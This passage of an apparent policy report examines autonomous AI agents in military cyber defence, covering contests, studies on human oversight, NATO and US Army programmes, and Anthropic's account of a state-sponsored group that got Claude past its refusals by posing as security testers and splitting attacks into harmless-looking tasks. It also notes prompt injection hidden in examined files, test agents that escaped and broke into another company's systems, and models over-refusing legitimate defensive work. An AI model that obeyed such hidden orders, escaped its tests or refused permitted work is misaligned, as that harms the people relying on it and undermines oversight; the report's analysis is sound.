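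Governments and NATO have so far published less detail about their trials. Britain's defence laboratory has funded work on trained defenders through its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence project, including *CybORG++* (2024), which offers a debugged version of the second CAGE contest. At NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in 2022, six teams defended the computers and power supply of an imaginary military base. Three had a prototype from the American government's Argonne National Laboratory, based on the NATO group's vehicle agent. The preliminary findings were that such an agent could help people recognise attacks. With only three teams in each group, any difference in results could easily have come from the teams' skill.

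### Finding and repairing flaws

Automated repair has produced stronger results. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year successor to the 2016 contest, held its final in August 2025. Seven systems that combined language models with older methods searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

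DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These systems worked on real software, unlike the 2016 machines.

Patch writing is easier to check than network defence. On a copy of the program that nobody depends on, a developer can confirm that the attack no longer works and that the program still does. Installing the patch on a headquarters server is a separate decision with its own risks. The contest is good evidence for letting software write patches, but little evidence on whether software should disconnect the server while an intruder is inside.

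### Language models as defenders

Early language models needed special software to guide them through attacks with several stages. Leading models now attack networks of several machines without such help, according to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined a hacking contest in which self-directed agents came second overall, ahead of most human teams. Sceptics could once reasonably argue that language models lost their way in long operations, but the remaining doubts about language-model defenders are mostly about their judgement.

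Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute describe trained agents as good at quick tactical choices but weak on unfamiliar networks. They treat this weakness as one part of a "control deficit". Language models may help because their training already covers a good deal about computers and they can explain their choices in words. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first study to put language models into the fourth CAGE contest alongside trained agents.

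The best recent figures are for sorting alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that models often missed attacks because they had not collected enough evidence. Asking a model to review its own work in the same conversation could add new errors. The paper's system makes the model commit to an explanation, tests that explanation in a separate review, and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. This cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4 to 3.1 per cent.

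The published scores imply that about 95 per cent of the alerts this system classified as attacks were real attacks. That share would be lower on a military network where attacks are much rarer than in the test. The paper still recommends human review of decisions with serious consequences.

An intruder may also tamper with the evidence. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that judged network traffic using several tools, some of which gave corrupted results. When the models accepted a corrupted answer, 95 per cent of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. An attacker who corrupts most of the tools can therefore often determine the models' judgement.

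The researchers added a score that showed which answer to trust. In 307 cases, models given the score still chose the corrupted answer although the score pointed to the right one, and in most of their explanations they cited the score as support for the wrong answer. A simple rule based on the same score never made this mistake. A supervisor who reads a model's explanation may therefore learn its stated reason for acting but not that it misread the evidence. It would be safer to show the supervisor the score itself.

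One way to limit such errors is to let the model recommend an action but have ordinary software check it before carrying it out. *PocketAgents* (2026) tested this in 18 trials against simulated attacks. The software accepted 13 requests to block traffic and rejected 4 reports because they were in the wrong format. In the remaining trial, the agent decided to take no action. Checking the format prevents the model from inventing a new kind of action, but a correctly written request can still name the wrong machine.

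Models trained to refuse hacking requests sometimes also refuse legitimate defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates of 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software and 43.8 per cent for strengthening a system's defences. If these refusals were independent, an agent that needed help with both tasks would get it only 37 per cent of the time. Stating that the agent had authority to do the work could make refusals more likely. Newer models may behave differently, but an armed force should test a model for such refusals before relying on it in an emergency.

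*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most language-model defenders kept a person in the loop and acted independently only on low-risk tasks. The survey attributed this to designers' caution rather than the systems' lack of ability. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

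### A machine's plans and those of 17 teams

A defensive operation also needs a plan for what to protect first and how many people to assign. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, published by Sarjakivi and Moilanen in February 2026, compared agents' plans with those from Locked Shields 2025, the Tallinn centre's large annual exercise. Seventeen human teams had received the same scenario and orders to defend a fictional country. Sarjakivi had led the winning Finnish team in 2022.

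The two researchers built five versions of a planning agent, adding better instructions, a document store, hand-picked background information and finally a war-gaming tool. They ran each version three times with each of three language models and kept the best answer from each combination, which left 15 plans. Three people who had led national teams at Locked Shields scored each plan from 1 to 10. They also judged whether it was workable and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable.

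The fourth version, with the hand-picked information, did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80 per cent for being workable. With GPT-5, its choice of what to defend got full marks. The war-gaming tool made the results worse, because the agent concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the full list of things to protect.

The agents did worst on staffing, proposing teams on average 85 per cent smaller than the human ones. The successful human teams were also smaller than average, but only by 23 per cent.

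The comparison with the human teams is indirect, because Sarjakivi and Moilanen did not have the teams' plans and reconstructed the main decisions from reports written after the exercise. The experts scored only the machine's plans, so nobody knows whether a human plan would have scored 7 or 9. Choosing the best of three answers favoured the agents, though the models are now more than a year old and newer ones might do better. The study supports using an agent to draft a plan for an officer to correct. Nobody carried out the agents' plans, so the study provides no evidence about letting an agent run the operation.

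### The British objection

In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a more general objection to autonomous defence. In it, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin (2026) reported the argument in detail in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

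Chismon argued that an attacker usually knows whether an attempt worked, because the malicious program either makes contact or does not. Software can use that signal to test thousands of variations. Defenders often have no clear sign of success. He also argued that a failed attack may do the attacker no harm, while a bad defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. Some board members, he wrote, would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. He therefore thought that a person had to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

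The tests support much of this argument. Nyberg and colleagues had to make up a penalty for every outage to measure their agents' success, and an agent's value changed with those penalties. But the argument is weaker for writing patches, where the AI Cyber Challenge had a clear test of success. Pre-authorisation also lets a commander be responsible for an action without approving it individually.

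The criteria in the NCSC's framework for judging automation are reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon advised starting with low-risk work such as summarising intelligence reports. *SecODD* (2026) proposes similar limits, borrowed from rules about where a self-driving car may operate. It would permit only actions that a person can interrupt and reverse, that stay within set bounds, and that investigators can reconstruct afterwards. The paper illustrates the scheme with two kinds of failure but does not test it on a working agent.

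The NCSC is also planning its own autonomous defence. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, its agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists automatic blocking of known malicious sites among the planned functions and says that individual organisations would control the agents on their networks. The plan is compatible with Chismon's argument if the agents begin with actions that are easy to undo. He acknowledged that the problem of making autonomous action safe enough to deploy was still unsolved.

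Waiting for a solution also has risks. Martin noted that the expected rise in attacks had not yet appeared in September. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was warning that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organisations. Faster attacks justify defenders acting with less certainty, but they don't reduce the harm a mistaken action can do.

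### Whether supervisors catch the errors

Human approval is useful only if people notice when the software is wrong. The best military evidence on whether they do comes from aircraft identification. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After receiving advice that was sometimes wrong, the cadets could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young people from the general public who had taken the same test three years earlier.

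Members of the public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9 per cent of the relevant trials, and the cadets were less prone to this error. But the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), although the advice was right or wrong at random. Trusting a well-tested system is usually sensible, but it may leave supervisors least alert when the system meets a case its testers never tried.

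Human judgement was probably easier to exercise in the experiment than it would be in cyber defence. The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an officer on the loop often first learns of an attack from the software that is responding to it.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew disregarded a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

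In a medical experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples with help from AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, while good advice corrected an error in 29. Time pressure did not make people give in to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a machine's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that needs one click to accept and a written explanation to refuse would therefore discourage people from correcting the machine.

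*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports the test closest to daily cyber defence. In it, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious e-mails, some with help from an agent whose mistakes included some planted by the researchers. The analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an e-mail malicious. They also saw the e-mails it had called harmless, which the commercial product closes without review. At the accuracy set for the experiment, the product would close one malicious e-mail in five. A security team could check a random sample of closed e-mails to estimate how often this happens, but it would still miss most of the malicious ones.

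## Armed forces after the first AI-run intrusions, 2025 and 2026

Most tests of automated defenders used scripted attackers, but in mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected real intruders who had used its language model, Claude, to do most of their work. Over the following year the US Army put AI agents on its own networks to hunt for intruders, and the White House ordered a programme in which private companies would break into foreign criminals' computers.

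### The espionage campaign of September 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Claude's training should have made it refuse such work, so the operators told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to many copies of Claude.

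| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Breaking in | Mapped the network, found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, above all on sensitive systems |
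| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep in the end |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, judging by the number and pace of its requests. People's share looks even smaller when measured by time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in, roughly 3 or 4 per cent of the total time. People appear to have had the larger role when measured by decisions, because they chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage.

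The operation needed a person's approval before the break-in, so Dotterrer and colleagues go too far in calling the attack "fully automated", even though they acknowledge limited human intervention. The operators were in the loop at such points, but each approval covered a whole stage, which made it close to pre-authorisation for the steps within that stage. Some outside security researchers were sceptical of the 80 to 90 per cent figure, partly because Anthropic published no network addresses or code samples that others could check.

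Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

When an attacker waits ten minutes for a colleague's approval, a duty officer gains about ten minutes to respond. Between approvals, however, Claude sent several requests a second at its busiest, and attackers with more reliable models may see less reason to pause.

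The campaign is a detailed public example of how a Chinese state-sponsored group has used agents, though the account comes from one company that could see only how its own model was used. Because the campaign was espionage, it is not evidence of what rules China's armed forces set for their own defensive agents. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted a move towards "intelligent warfare", and China created a separate Cyberspace Force in April 2024, but neither is evidence of who must approve an automated response.

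### The Army's exercise in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war. An adversary was using AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting to each defence faster than people could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing tools could help and how to protect a network that mixes new equipment with very old systems.

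In the Army's AI cyber wargame with industry, each executive offered suggestions and then answered questions from officers and officials, but nobody simulated the battle, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The scenario assumed that people would be too slow, so the exercise could not test that assumption. Many of the participating companies sell the kind of tool that the scenario called for.

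Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to work on, none of them a product. The most important was deciding how much risk the Army should accept from agents, and he asked his staff to draw up a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether the amount of human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

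The participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate hostile agents, and which processes the Army could eventually automate completely, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Eubank thought agents had to do more than assist people. If they are merely "augmenting the human", he said, "then we're going to be more behind than we believe."

The rule for acting without approval gives Pugh's idea some support, because an alarm is more likely to be true when attacks are more frequent. This holds even if the appetite for risk stays the same. In the earlier example, with 10 attack events a day, an alarm had a 0.09 per cent chance of being true. If war raised the number of attack events to 1,000, the same detector would produce about 900 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. The chance that an alarm was true would rise to about 8 per cent, above the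 4.8 per cent needed to isolate the supply server without approval. The same software could therefore reasonably isolate that server on its own in wartime but wait for a person in peacetime.

But the server is also worth more in a war. If wrongly isolating it did ten times as much harm and the damage from the attack stayed the same, the required certainty would rise to 33 per cent. Somebody also has to decide when the wartime setting applies. The attack on the KA-SAT network came on the morning of Russia's invasion, so a commander would have had almost no time to change the setting.

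### Agents on the Army's networks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test and broke into another company's systems. The next month Eubank, the Army's cyber chief, revealed that his command had been building agents since April. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reported that Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, trained each agent to do a job that a person normally does, such as analysing a suspicious machine. The command was using 17 "agentic mission elements" and protection elements to search the Defense Department's network every day.

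Searching is easier to delegate to agents than responding. Eubank said that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk", and that the command had not let any agent accept risk by itself. At the same conference, Pugh described the next step, in which Project Griffin's agents would respond to attacks with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. He also wanted Panoptic Junction, an existing tool that identifies possible threats, to be able to act on them.

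By October the task force was moving agents from an isolated test environment into the Army's part of the network, with people checking their work and retraining them. Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed and that the command meant to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army had chosen two of the more than 100 companies that had applied to take part in Griffin.

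A clean record is a sensible reason to loosen an agent's limits, but how far depends on how many tasks it covers, and Eubank gave no number. If an agent has completed *n* independent tasks without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). After 300 clean tasks, the rate could be 1 per cent, so an agent that then handled 10,000 alarms a day might make 100 serious errors daily. The agent would need about 30,000 clean tasks to show that its rate was below one in 10,000, and even that record would be weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who behaved differently.

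The timetable has changed since July 2025, when, according to *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), the command's plan projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

US Cyber Command directs cyber operations for all the armed services. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in an April 2026 interview that existing military rules already covered the danger of an AI system hitting civilian targets. If the command trained a model to hack a whole country, he said, it would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would test whether the model avoided them. He said the command was trying out different levels of oversight but would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

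That promise still allows an agent to act by itself while an officer watches. Novotny made it in an interview, not in a published policy, and has since left the post. The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* reported that Ronzelle Green had replaced him and that the command's request for AI money had risen from $5 million to $138 million. One aim was to respond faster than human operators could alone. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, drew on documents obtained by The Intercept to report that the military was also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries.

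### Written approval for each operation

The White House chose a stricter procedure for private companies. President Trump's order of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, creates a programme in which American companies act against foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies may secretly enter a group's computers to collect information, or disrupt or destroy its systems and data.

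An operation would go roughly as follows:

1. A company that has passed vetting proposes an operation, perhaps using information from a business that criminals have attacked.
2. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, consult each other. Officials also check that the plan does not interfere with other agencies' work.
3. The directors review the plan and give written approval and direction.
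4. The company acts under government supervision. If it discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

Lawyers disagree about whether this is "hacking back". The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), says it is not, because companies may act only with express government approval. Another law firm, Cooley, says it is in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about the term. A company still may not retaliate on its own initiative, but with government approval it may attack a hacker on a victim's behalf.

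How much automation the order allows depends largely on how much the directors can approve at once. The order requires them to review every "cyber operations package", but its public text does not limit how many computers a package may cover, or for how long. A person is in the loop if a package names one server and one action, but if it covers 500 servers for a month, an AI agent could choose among them under a single approval, which would be pre-authorisation. The public text calls for automation to streamline the programme but does not mention AI agents. A classified annex may be more specific.

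Attribution could also cause problems. Officials must assume that a group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Hackers who spy for a ministry and also steal for themselves could therefore qualify as ordinary criminals, but the ministry might not see an attack on them as action against criminals.

The programme has no results yet. The directors had until 11 October to write its procedures. On 15 October DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the government was still recruiting leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

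### Has capability outrun control?

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute disagree with Novotny about the rules. They argue that the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and oversight requirements all assume that a person is making the decisions, and that agents therefore leave gaps. They call the distance between what agents can do and people's means of using them responsibly the "control deficit". It has four parts:

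- Agents are unreliable outside controlled environments, and attackers can manipulate them.
- Operators do not trust agents whose reasons they cannot see or whose conduct seems unethical.
- Laws and policies do not settle who answers for an agent's actions or how it should comply with legal standards.
- The same advances help attackers, including some who previously lacked the skill.

They argue that these parts reinforce one another. Operators distrust flawed technology, so organisations delay using it and lawmakers lack the experience to write good rules. Without good rules, the technology spreads to adversaries, whose progress then pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the flaws.

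Dotterrer and colleagues give a convincing account of how intruders can manipulate language models. A model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text, so an intruder can hide an order in a file that the model has to examine. They cite researchers who broke 12 published defences against this, with success rates above 90 per cent. One developer has since reported a rate of 1 per cent in its own tests. But at that rate, an intruder who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

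They also recommend a guideline from Meta, which advises against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions in one agent. An agent that defends a military network needs all three, because it reads the army's logs, examines whatever the intruder has sent and disconnects machines. Splitting the work between two agents would help only if the one with the power to act did not automatically follow instructions from the one that had read the intruder's text.

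The loop itself is less convincing, because flawed technology does not always produce distrust. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an unreliable adviser if they heard that it was well tested. Distrust also need not stop deployment. Eubank's command deployed agents within months by giving them narrow jobs, and it was revising their limits every day based on experience.

The link between weak rules and stronger adversaries is the hardest to defend. Better rules for the US Army's agents would not have stopped the group that used Claude, because it was a customer of a private company. The group lost access when that company closed its accounts. Dotterrer and colleagues put both rules for military agents and control over access to models under governance, but their research agenda treats access as "structurally independent" of the work on technology and trust.

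Pressure from adversaries is easier to document. "We need these capabilities now," Pugh told reporters after the exercise. But the same pressure can lead to funding for repairs, and Cyber Command's AI budget has grown greatly.

Even if all four links exist, the gap need not keep growing. If each link passes on 70 per cent of any change, one trip around the loop returns 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the original problem. With repeated trips, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 times the original. The gap would grow indefinitely only if each trip returned at least as much as went in. Dotterrer and colleagues did not measure any of the links. They developed the idea in weekly discussions over three months and describe their analysis as interpretive.

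Only a coordinated programme can work if the loop is as strong as they believe. If it is weak, an army can make useful progress with modest repairs, such as making sure that an agent reports any supervisor's order it discards.

### Approval in advance, and where it should end

Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, has a simpler proposal, which is to pre-authorise narrow, reversible measures on systems the defender controls and reserve action abroad for governments.

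He would apply the same principle to companies that host AI agents. Governments would define thresholds in advance, and once an agent crossed one, the company could revoke its access, isolate its resources, suspend it or put it into a safe mode. Public authorities would be responsible for any further action. He would give companies this role because they may have direct technical control that a government lacks. He also cites Microsoft, which detected destructive software on Ukrainian networks hours before the 2022 invasion and sent out new protections through its security product.

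Baldoni presents the August memorandum as consistent with this approach. He describes it as covering only surveillance, but it also permits destructive operations. This does not weaken his argument, because both require written approval.

His idea of a system the defender controls is harder to apply. A cloud company controls the machine it suspends, but the services running on it may belong to a hospital or an army. "Reversible" has a similar weakness, because a company can restart a server in a minute and still be unable to recover the hours of work the hospital lost. People who want human approval for each action can also point to the danger that the software will repeat one mistake across many machines. A cap on how many machines it may isolate before asking for approval would limit that danger, but would slow the defence during a very large attack.

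Those who favour wider delegation object that Baldoni's limit leaves the attacker's machines alone. An adversary with thousands of agents can try again after every block with almost no effort. Eubank said that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic against such attacks. Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, who formerly led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, argued that the United States should constantly be "sparring as far away from our territory as we can", Axios reported. She did not call for machines to do this without approval, but a response that waits for a minister's approval may come too late if the attacks come at machine speed.

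The case for delegation is strongest once a war has begun. Suppose that analysts have spent months studying a server used only by the enemy's army. Attribution is no longer in doubt, and a mistake would be much less serious than an attack on a neutral hospital. If a mistaken strike would cost 10 million euros and delay would cost 100 million, the rule for acting without approval requires only 9 per cent certainty.

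Baldoni's proposal may allow for this case. He requires a government to authorise action abroad, but does not say that it must authorise each action separately. A cabinet could permit an agent to disable any of 40 listed enemy servers during the next 48 hours, if one of them began an attack. This would fit his aim of "operational freedom within predefined political limits".

The disagreement is therefore about servers that are not on any list. Supporters of delegation can argue that attackers will quickly move to those servers, and they are probably right, but nobody has checked who owns the servers or what else they are used for. The White House wanted officials to review each operation first, even against criminals with no military backing.

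Baldoni also wants the United States and its European allies to adopt compatible procedures for containing attacks and deploying defensive agents. Without compatible procedures, an agent might have permission to isolate a server in Virginia but not one in Frankfurt, even if the same company runs both and the intruder is moving between them.

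## NATO and its European members in 2026

NATO is an obvious place for the United States and its European allies to agree on the compatible procedures that Baldoni wants. In 2026 the alliance published research on human control of military AI, asked companies to propose cyber experiments, and gave its staff access to advanced American models. It has not yet said publicly what an agent on an allied network may do without approval.

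### Seventeen ways to keep control

On 14 January, the NATO Science and Technology Organization published *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. A group of specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had spent four years on the subject. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the research started from the observation that almost everyone agrees people need meaningful control on future battlefields, but they disagree about what this means in practice.

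The group described control as part of a "socio-technical system", meaning the machine together with the people, training and organisation around it, rather than as a feature that a machine either has or lacks. Officers at two headquarters could both be on the loop for the same isolation software and have different degrees of control over it. A trained officer who knows which operation each server supports and can reconnect a machine with one command has much more control than a newcomer on the night shift who is watching three systems at once.

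GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) describes a NATO report that offers 17 possible methods for maintaining human control, including technical design practices, measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations. The report recommends designing systems around their users and considering human control throughout a system's life.

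Design practices fit cyber defence well. For example, if designers never give an agent the command to delete files, nobody has to stop it from deleting them. Measuring situational awareness is harder. A common test is to freeze an exercise without warning and ask the operators what is happening. An officer supervising a defensive agent might have to name the machines it has just isolated and the services that have stopped. But the agent may have isolated a dozen machines before the first question, so a good score would show that the officer could correct a mistake but would give very little evidence of whether the officer could have prevented it.

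The advice about a system's whole life is probably the most useful, because so much of the control over fast software has to come before it acts. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO research paper that builds on the group's work, lists several reasons for involving people, including performance, safety, legality and ethical commitments. These reasons can conflict. Requiring approval for every block might reassure a lawyer and ruin the defence. For software that isolates machines, people might divide their decisions like this:

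| Stage | What people decide | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which commands the agent has | It gets an administrator's full powers because that is easier |
| Testing | How many wrong isolations to accept | The test network has no ordinary users |
| Before an operation | Which servers it must leave alone | The list is out of date |
| During an operation | Whether to stop or reverse an action | The officer hears about it too late |
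| Afterwards | Whether to change its limits | Nobody recorded why it acted |
| After an update | Whether the old tests still count | The supplier changed the model without warning |

The group also uses the "holistic bowtie model" from a 2024 book chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model connects the person and the machine with their organisation, society, and eventually the Earth and space. The wider levels matter in cyber defence because isolating a server in a commercial data centre can affect people with no connection to NATO. However, the model is too broad for a duty officer to use in deciding which server to spare.

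If an agent loses contact with its supervisors, the fourth row of the table no longer applies, and oversight depends entirely on the first three. At least one company wanted to know how NATO would handle that case.

### What the transformation command wanted

The question came up in connection with the call for cyber experiments from NATO's transformation command, HQ SACT. The command gave companies, universities and governments until 20 March 2026 to send in proposals of up to ten pages, but did not promise to buy anything. First experiments usually last about six months, and each had to produce something tangible, such as a prototype or a tested concept.

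The call's scope was narrower than the phrase "cyberspace operations" suggests. HQ SACT separates technical work, which keeps machines and networks secure, from mission-level work, which helps a commander plan, carry out and assess an operation. It excluded technical work, such as real-time network monitoring. An agent that detected strange traffic on a server and isolated it would therefore have been out of scope, while one that told the commander that the server handled fuel orders for a convoy, and then compared ways of coping without it, would have been in scope. Most of the automated responses on the lower part of the ladder are technical work, so the call is weak evidence about NATO's plans for them.

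For missions, HQ SACT wanted tools for planning and targeting, AI tools for assessing the damage from an operation, and agentic AI (software built from autonomous agents) that could carry out whole workflows. The aim was to free staff "for more strategic tasks". None of these tools would attack anything by itself, but they could influence decisions, because an officer given three options will usually choose one of them. Sarjakivi and Moilanen, whose planning agents proposed teams far smaller than the human ones, concluded that people and machines still need to plan together.

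A footnote bans proposals to develop cyber effects, but the call's list of topics under offensive operations includes the "development" of cyber effects as well as their integration into targeting. This inconsistency is probably due to loose drafting, and "development" may mean planning an effect. The footnote is the better guide because it cites policy.

HQ SACT invited ideas for "cyber identity armies", large numbers of online personas divided into specialised classes, each with its own tasks and rules of engagement. It described them as instruments of national influence that could achieve strategic effects. It did not say whether people or software would run the personas. If software ran them, an experiment with them would come very close to developing an effect.

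The experiments could not have shown much about how reliable the tools were, because the command offered only limited, unclassified data, such as one or two synthetic operation plans, a single mission scenario and a few sets of security incidents. Even if a tool handled 20 incidents without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

### Two questions the command deferred

NATO Allied Command Transformation answered 84 questions about the call on 9 March, in *RFI-ACT-SACT-26-26-Cyberspace Warfare Development and Experimentation Campaign Q&A #1* (2026). One was whether it had set limits for experiments in which defensive operations continue autonomously after the link to the human in the loop fails. Another was whether allies could ever delegate authority to one another under rules agreed in advance, for use when communications are poor. The command replied to both that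 it would discuss such details if it selected a company to deliver a product for NATO operations.

This reply may mean little, because NATO Allied Command Transformation gave practically the same one to ten other questions, including one about whether allies share communications infrastructure and one about how important it is to conceal the source of an offensive operation. When a matter was secret, it replied instead that the matter exceeded the classification of the exchange, which it did seven times. It did not give that reply to the two questions about authority, which is slight evidence that the answers are not secret, though whoever filled in the table may have been in a hurry.

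The question about lost contact also concerned the limits of an experiment. NATO could have firm rules for real operations even if its transformation command had none for its trials. The North Atlantic Council and the commanders who run operations would set those rules, and a command that tests new ideas would have no authority to announce them. The deferral therefore does not show whether NATO permits or forbids autonomous defence when contact is lost, nor does it show that nobody there has thought about it.

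The reply shows only that in March 2026 a company planning such an experiment could not get a limit from the command that might run it. The command would not discuss limits until it had chosen a supplier, so the company has to design its agent first, and the public may never learn what the two sides agreed.

A bidder also asked whether the command would supply simulated rules of engagement that separate automated failover (switching to a backup system) from tasks that need a person's positive confirmation. The command replied, "Yes, if needed." It was therefore willing to run an experiment in which some actions go ahead without confirmation, although failover is among the least harmful of these. The command also called audit an essential part of commanding cyber operations. A log can record when an agent isolated a server without recording why, but when a bidder asked whether the command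 expected a record of the reasons for decisions involving several allies, such as turning down a request for a sovereign cyber effect, it deferred that answer too.

### What an answer could look like

The simple rule for acting without approval can help set a limit for lost contact. In the earlier example, half an hour's delay cost 100,000 euros and wrongly isolating a supply server cost 5,000, so isolation required 4.8 per cent certainty. If the link failed for six hours and the damage grew steadily, waiting would cost 1.2 million euros and the required certainty would fall to 0.4 per cent. On these figures, an agent that has lost contact should have far more freedom to act.

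During an outage, nobody may be able to reconnect a wrongly isolated server until the link returns. If the cost of the mistake also grows twelvefold, to 60,000 euros, the required certainty is 4.8 per cent again. An outage therefore justifies giving the agent more freedom only if somebody on site can undo its mistakes. A commander could give a fairly simple order that lets the agent isolate servers at sites with a technician on duty and only block traffic elsewhere.

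Delegation between allies would need more negotiation. Two neighbouring allies that share a supply network could agree that if one country's command centre has been silent for 20 minutes, the other may isolate any of 30 listed servers on that country's side. Consent in advance would remove most of the legal difficulty. The country that owns the servers would be responsible for the list, and its neighbour would be responsible for each use of it. However, an attacker who can silence a command centre can also trigger the neighbour's authority to act. The allies could require a second sign, such as matching evidence of an intrusion on both networks, but this would delay their response.

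An agreement like this is much harder to imagine for a sovereign cyber effect, because members want to keep their tools secret.

Officers could try either arrangement in a tabletop exercise, without giving any software real authority. NATO Allied Command Transformation may soon have a suitable tool. In the summer it published its *Request for Proposal for AI-Assisted Tabletop Exercise (TTX) Framework for Cyberspace Operations* (2026), with bids due by 5 August. The first phase was to run until the end of December, with an option to continue until June 2027.

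### Agents at Crossed Swords

Operators worked with real AI agents at Crossed Swords, an annual exercise that the Tallinn centre ran from 2 to 6 November 2026. Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, counted more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the exercise trains people for offensive cyber operations and combines these with physical military action.

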